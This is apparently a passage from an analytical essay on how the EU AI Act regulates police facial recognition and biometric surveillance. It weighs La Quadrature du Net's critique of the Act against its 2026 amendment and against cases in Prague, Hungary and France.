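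Administrative searches are also outside the ban. In some countries, the search for a vulnerable missing person is administrative if nobody suspects a crime, and the European Commission considers that the GDPR then governs it. As a result, an authority may not need the permission required by Article 5 to look for a confused elderly man with live facial recognition, although police using it to look for a kidnapped child in the same place would.

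The national security exclusion, which France had fought for, is potentially much larger. Under Article 2(3), it covers systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An intelligence service could scan the station for a foreign spy without being bound by the act, but police using the same cameras to find the robber would have to follow it. Terrorism is harder to classify, because it is both an Annex II offence and a threat to national security. A government that treated a search for terrorists purely as a national security matter could avoid the judge, the notification and the annual report. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still limit what it could do.

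### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of any of the rules on live or post identification described here. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the additions to Article 5 concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The omnibus also made a small change to the rights assessment, in which police may now reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment.

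The amendment postponed the start of Article 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for remote biometric identification and the other uses listed in Annex III. Police who searched the station's recording in December 2026 would therefore not yet need permission under Article 26(10). They would still have to follow the national rules that implement the EU's data protection directive for police, which allows such use of biometric data only where it is strictly necessary and authorised by law.

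Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems into line if those systems are already in service when the duties begin and their design does not change significantly. The 2024 act already set that deadline, but the postponement gives police another 16 months to install systems that benefit from it. Article 5 has no such grace period, so the restrictions on live identification already apply to both old and new systems.

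## What was La Quadrature du Net's verdict, and does it hold up?

La Quadrature du Net published *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue* on 22 May 2024, the day after the member states gave the act final approval. It described the law as "tailor-made" for the technology industry, the police and large bureaucracies "eager to automate social control".

Its allies had reacted earlier and more mildly. EDRi responded on 9 December 2023, the day after the deal and before the legal text existed. In *EU AI Act* (2023), it acknowledged "some limited gains", including conditions on live identification that were narrower than governments had wanted. But its policy adviser Ella Jakubowska found it hard to be excited about a law that had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". LQDN had signed the open letter to the negotiators the day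 before, but seems to have published no assessment of its own that month.

Reclaim Your Face then issued a statement, which LQDN republished. The news agency Pressenza dates the original to 18 January 2024. By then the limit on post identification had disappeared during drafting, and Reclaim Your Face concluded that the act would leave "the vast majority" of dangerous biometric mass surveillance practices legal.

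In its own analysis in May, LQDN went beyond biometrics and attacked welfare scoring, industry-written standards and the act's environmental promises. It called the facial recognition exceptions "feet in the door" that governments would probably extend to new situations.

### Does the act legalise live facial recognition?

In a strict legal sense, the verdict does not hold up. Article 5(5) leaves each state to decide whether to allow live identification, and recital 38 makes clear that the act does not itself give police the legal basis they need under data protection law. If a country passes no law allowing live identification, the ban on police use there is complete. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker has made the general point that an exception to a ban is not a permission. AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations asked the German government to use its freedom under the act to ban biometric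 mass surveillance without exceptions.

Supporters of the deal presented it as strict regulation where there had been none. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Breton (2023), the EU's internal market commissioner, celebrated Europe as the first continent to set clear rules for AI. According to Reclaim Your Face, Parliament's lead negotiators assured their colleagues that they had ruled out biometric mass surveillance. Supporters exaggerated too. EU data protection law already restricted police use of biometric data, and the act added a closed list of permitted purposes, approval by a judge or independent authority, and yearly reports.

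Jakubowska's wording, "taken steps to legalise", is easier to defend than saying outright that the practice has been legalised. A government that wants to use live facial recognition can now copy the permitted purposes and the procedure from EU law and tell its parliament that the EU considers them acceptable.

Campaigners also answer that oversight comes after the harm. This is only partly true for live identification, because police need permission beforehand except in urgent cases. The objection is stronger for searches of recordings, where the rules on permission are looser. Refusing permission afterwards also does not help someone who stayed away from a demonstration because of the cameras.

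### Race, religion and political opinion

La Quadrature du Net's most alarming claim concerns Article 5(1)(g), which bans systems that use biometric data to work out a person's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It wrote that an exception "makes clear" that the police can use biometric data in this way.

The last clause exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, and then the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read on their own, those last words could exempt anything police do with biometric categories, which is presumably how LQDN understood them. But then the ban would hardly apply to the police, and it would be odd for lawmakers to place so large an exemption after one about sorting images.

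Recital 30 supports a narrower reading. Its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which it describes as useful to law enforcement. On that reading, police could filter a lawful collection of photographs for red hair if a witness remembers a red-haired attacker, but they could not run software over footage of a march to guess which participants are Muslim or gay. LQDN's reading is possible if one badly drafted phrase is taken literally, but the act does not make it "clear". The narrower reading is more convincing, though only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

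Skin colour is a harder case. Reclaim Your Face warned that police would be allowed to use it to categorise people in CCTV footage. Skin colour is a visible feature like hair colour, but a search for dark-skinned people will often amount to a search by race. The coalition's warning is therefore more plausible than LQDN's broader claim, although such a search could still break the EU's rules against discrimination.

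A badge is an object, so software that looks only for a badge uses no biometric data and falls outside the ban. France therefore does not need this clause to search for people by a badge, as it wishes to do.

The national security exclusion is also a more direct route to what LQDN feared. An intelligence service acting purely for national security does not have to comply with Article 5, so the wording of the last clause makes no difference to that service. In May 2025, the French MP Bernalicis connected this exclusion with the inference of political and religious beliefs in a written question to the government, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*. Maggiore and colleagues likewise warned of facial recognition aimed at people's suspected politics or religion.

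### Emotion recognition

The campaigners were right about emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(f) bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The AI Act therefore lets police use software that is supposed to detect lies, if they follow the rules for high-risk systems and have a legal basis in other law.

The European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) reviewed the list of bans. The Commission had received 547 responses to a consultation, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further prohibitions. Many of the proposals on biometrics were for a wider ban on emotion recognition, and several respondents were particularly worried about its use on migrants. The Commission counted everyone who made no comment as satisfied with the existing list, so the consultation is weak evidence of how much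 support a wider ban would have.

The Commission saw no immediate need to change Article 5, because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules failed to protect people. This argument is weak, since those rules will not apply until December 2027. The Commission also pointed out that users of emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. But Article 50(3) exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, which are the ones the campaigners fear most. The Commission agreed that the subject needed further examination.

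### Algorithmic video surveillance

La Quadrature du Net reached the right conclusion about algorithmic video surveillance, but part of its reasoning was wrong. It thought that the ban on live identification seemed to cover many such systems, and that police could avoid the ban by running them later instead of live. The software France tested for the Olympics runs live and still falls outside the ban, because it does not identify anyone.

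LQDN had argued during the Olympics debate that gestures and gait are biometric data. The final act's definition is closer to this view than the draft's was. It covers data on physical or behavioural characteristics and omits the draft's words about "unique identification", although a recital still refers readers to the definition in data protection law. The change makes little difference to the ban, which still requires identification and so does not cover systems that analyse behaviour without identifying anyone. Parliament's defeated amendment on behaviour would have covered them.

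Such software can still fall under the act's other rules. It may count as emotion recognition, and therefore as high-risk, if it infers from people's movements that they are angry or about to attack someone. Software that only measures crowd density is probably not high-risk.

### Who benefits from the act?

Good evidence supports LQDN's broader complaint that the act suits the police and industry. Police register high-risk systems out of public view, and Article 6(3) lets developers exempt a system in a high-risk area from most of the duties by deciding that it poses no significant risk. This loophole has an important limit that LQDN did not mention. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

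LQDN was also too sweeping when it wrote that the act seemed to permit every kind of police AI it was fighting, including predictive policing. Article 5(1)(d) forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, and EDRi had already listed this partial ban among the deal's results. Software that scores neighbourhoods instead of people remains legal, and LQDN was probably right that the act doesn't even classify it as high-risk.

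Calling the act "tailor-made" also fits badly with its effect in Prague, where it forced the police to switch off cameras they had been using for years.

### The Czech Republic

According to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, Czech police had run live facial recognition at Václav Havel Airport since 2018. EDRi's Czech member, Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), had long criticised the system, and the country's data protection office agreed. The police shut it down in August 2025. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reported that the police cited changes to Czech law in line with the AI Act, under which a judge would have to authorise any future use.

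The interruption did not last. The system's administrator applied for court approval in December 2025, and the High Court in Prague granted it before the end of the year, according to danovky.cz, a Czech legal and tax site. Pitterlingová's *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport* reports that the court accepted that the cameras interfere with privacy and data protection but allowed them in the monitored areas of the airport. In February 2026, police were preparing to resume operation and described the system as isolated and temporary, according to Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026). EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan* later reported that the system was running again.

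This is the clearest known case of a state using the act's exceptions, and it partly supports each side. The police had installed the cameras in Prague years before the act, on a doubtful legal basis. The act stopped their use for several months and made the police ask a judge for approval. But the change in Czech law that the police cited when they switched the cameras off also allowed them to turn the cameras back on with a court's approval, which gave the system a firmer legal basis than before.

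The permission also raises doubts. Article 5 requires authorisation for each use and allows police only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for. Pitterlingová describes a system that compares passengers with a police reference database to improve airport security and find suspects, including people with altered documents. If the database is large and the permission lasts for months, the system would be close to the continuous screening the act was supposed to prevent.

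While the law was still a proposal, Reclaim Your Face's *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* warned that almost anyone could end up on the watchlist and that the cameras could spread beyond airports. It also reported that the government had cut the storage period for data on unrecognised visitors from 90 days to 30. Deleting the data almost instantly would make a scan harmless to passers-by, but 30 days is still much longer than that.

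### Hungary

Hungary's parliament passed its law in March 2025, within 24 hours and without public debate, according to Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups. It took effect on 15 April and lets the authorities ban events such as Pride marches under the country's rules on what children may see. eucrim's *Hungary* reports that people who attend a banned event risk a fine of up to €500, and that police may use facial recognition against suspects in all petty offences, including this one.

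None of this fits the exceptions for live identification, because attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence. A Commission spokesperson said that legality under the act would depend on whether police used real-time or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Officers are probably breaking the ban if they check photographs while the marchers are still in the street, but the ban does not apply if they wait until the next day. The weaker rules on post identification do not start until December 2027. LQDN asked in 2021 what difference a few hours made to the people in the crowd, and for these marchers it makes very little.

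Heise online's *Pride parades* reported that another Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said Brussels would not hesitate to act. Yet ECNL's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) shows that in October 2025 civil society groups were still asking the Commission to protect people at a Pride march in the city of Pécs. Hungary's supreme court had by then provided some protection. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that on 31 May 2025 the court overturned a police decision, made five days earlier, to ban a march under the new law.

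The Hungarian government expanded its existing facial recognition law because it wanted to suppress Pride, not because of the AI Act. The act gave opponents a legal argument, but Parliament's text of June 2023 would have given them a more useful one, because it would have limited searches of such footage to serious cross-border crime.

### France

The first French trial of algorithmic video surveillance ended in March 2025 with unfavourable technical results. An MP quoted the official evaluation in a parliamentary debate (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026*, 2026). The evaluators found that performance was hard to judge and varied with the task, and that results for crowd movements were still uncertain.

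The Sénat, the upper house, considered the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping or abandoning the system. It saw some reasons to continue the trial. The Paris police, the rail and metro operators and the city of Cannes had welcomed the software, and the independent evaluation committee had found nothing in its design that infringed civil liberties. That finding counts against LQDN, though it concerns a trial with strict limits and not the wider use that followed.

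The government first tried to extend the trial to 2027 through an amendment to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck this out on 24 April 2025 for a procedural reason. As La Quadrature du Net (2025) explained in a submission to the Council on a later law, the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. Bernalicis nevertheless described the decision as a defence of fundamental principles. Because the objection was procedural, the government was free to try again, and it obtained the extension to 2027 by citing the 2030 Olympics.

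A security law known as RIPOST then went further. Parliament adopted it in July 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) sets out what changed:

- the "experiment" now runs until 2030;
- police may use the software around buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, and no longer only at events;
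- an authorisation can last three months and is renewable for as long as the threat persists.

LQDN expects almost permanent surveillance in some places, noting that the authorities have already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. The government's amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, did require the authorities to suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer hold. How much this limits surveillance depends on the list of eligible buildings, which the interior ministry had not published when LQDN wrote in September 2026. Parliament also rejected an amendment to legalise similar software in supermarkets.

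France is the best evidence for LQDN's prediction that a temporary measure would become permanent and spread. But it is poor evidence that the AI Act was responsible, because France legalised the software a year before the act existed, and the act contains little about it.

The same is true of facial recognition on recordings. French police compare images with a criminal records database that can include people who were never prosecuted. They did so up to a million times in 2024, according to the investigative outlet Disclose, cited in La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026). The act's rules on such searches were then still years from applying.

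### La Quadrature du Net since 2024

LQDN concluded in its May 2024 analysis that the act would be of no use and that opponents would have to find other means of struggle. It does not appear to have revised that verdict, and its work in 2025 and 2026 has largely followed from it. In early 2025 it won a case in the Grenoble administrative court, which ordered a municipality to stop using BriefCam, a video analysis program. Biometric Update's *EU ban on unacceptable AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* quotes LQDN calling the ruling an "unprecedented victory". The court ruled before the AI Act's bans took effect, so LQDN did not need the bans to win.

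Since then it has concentrated on French legislation. In September 2026 it attacked RIPOST as another step in a strategy of gradual normalisation, and urged shoppers to report illegal video analysis in supermarkets. In October, after police broke up school blockades and demonstrations, it called the legal basis for their use of facial recognition "very contestable".
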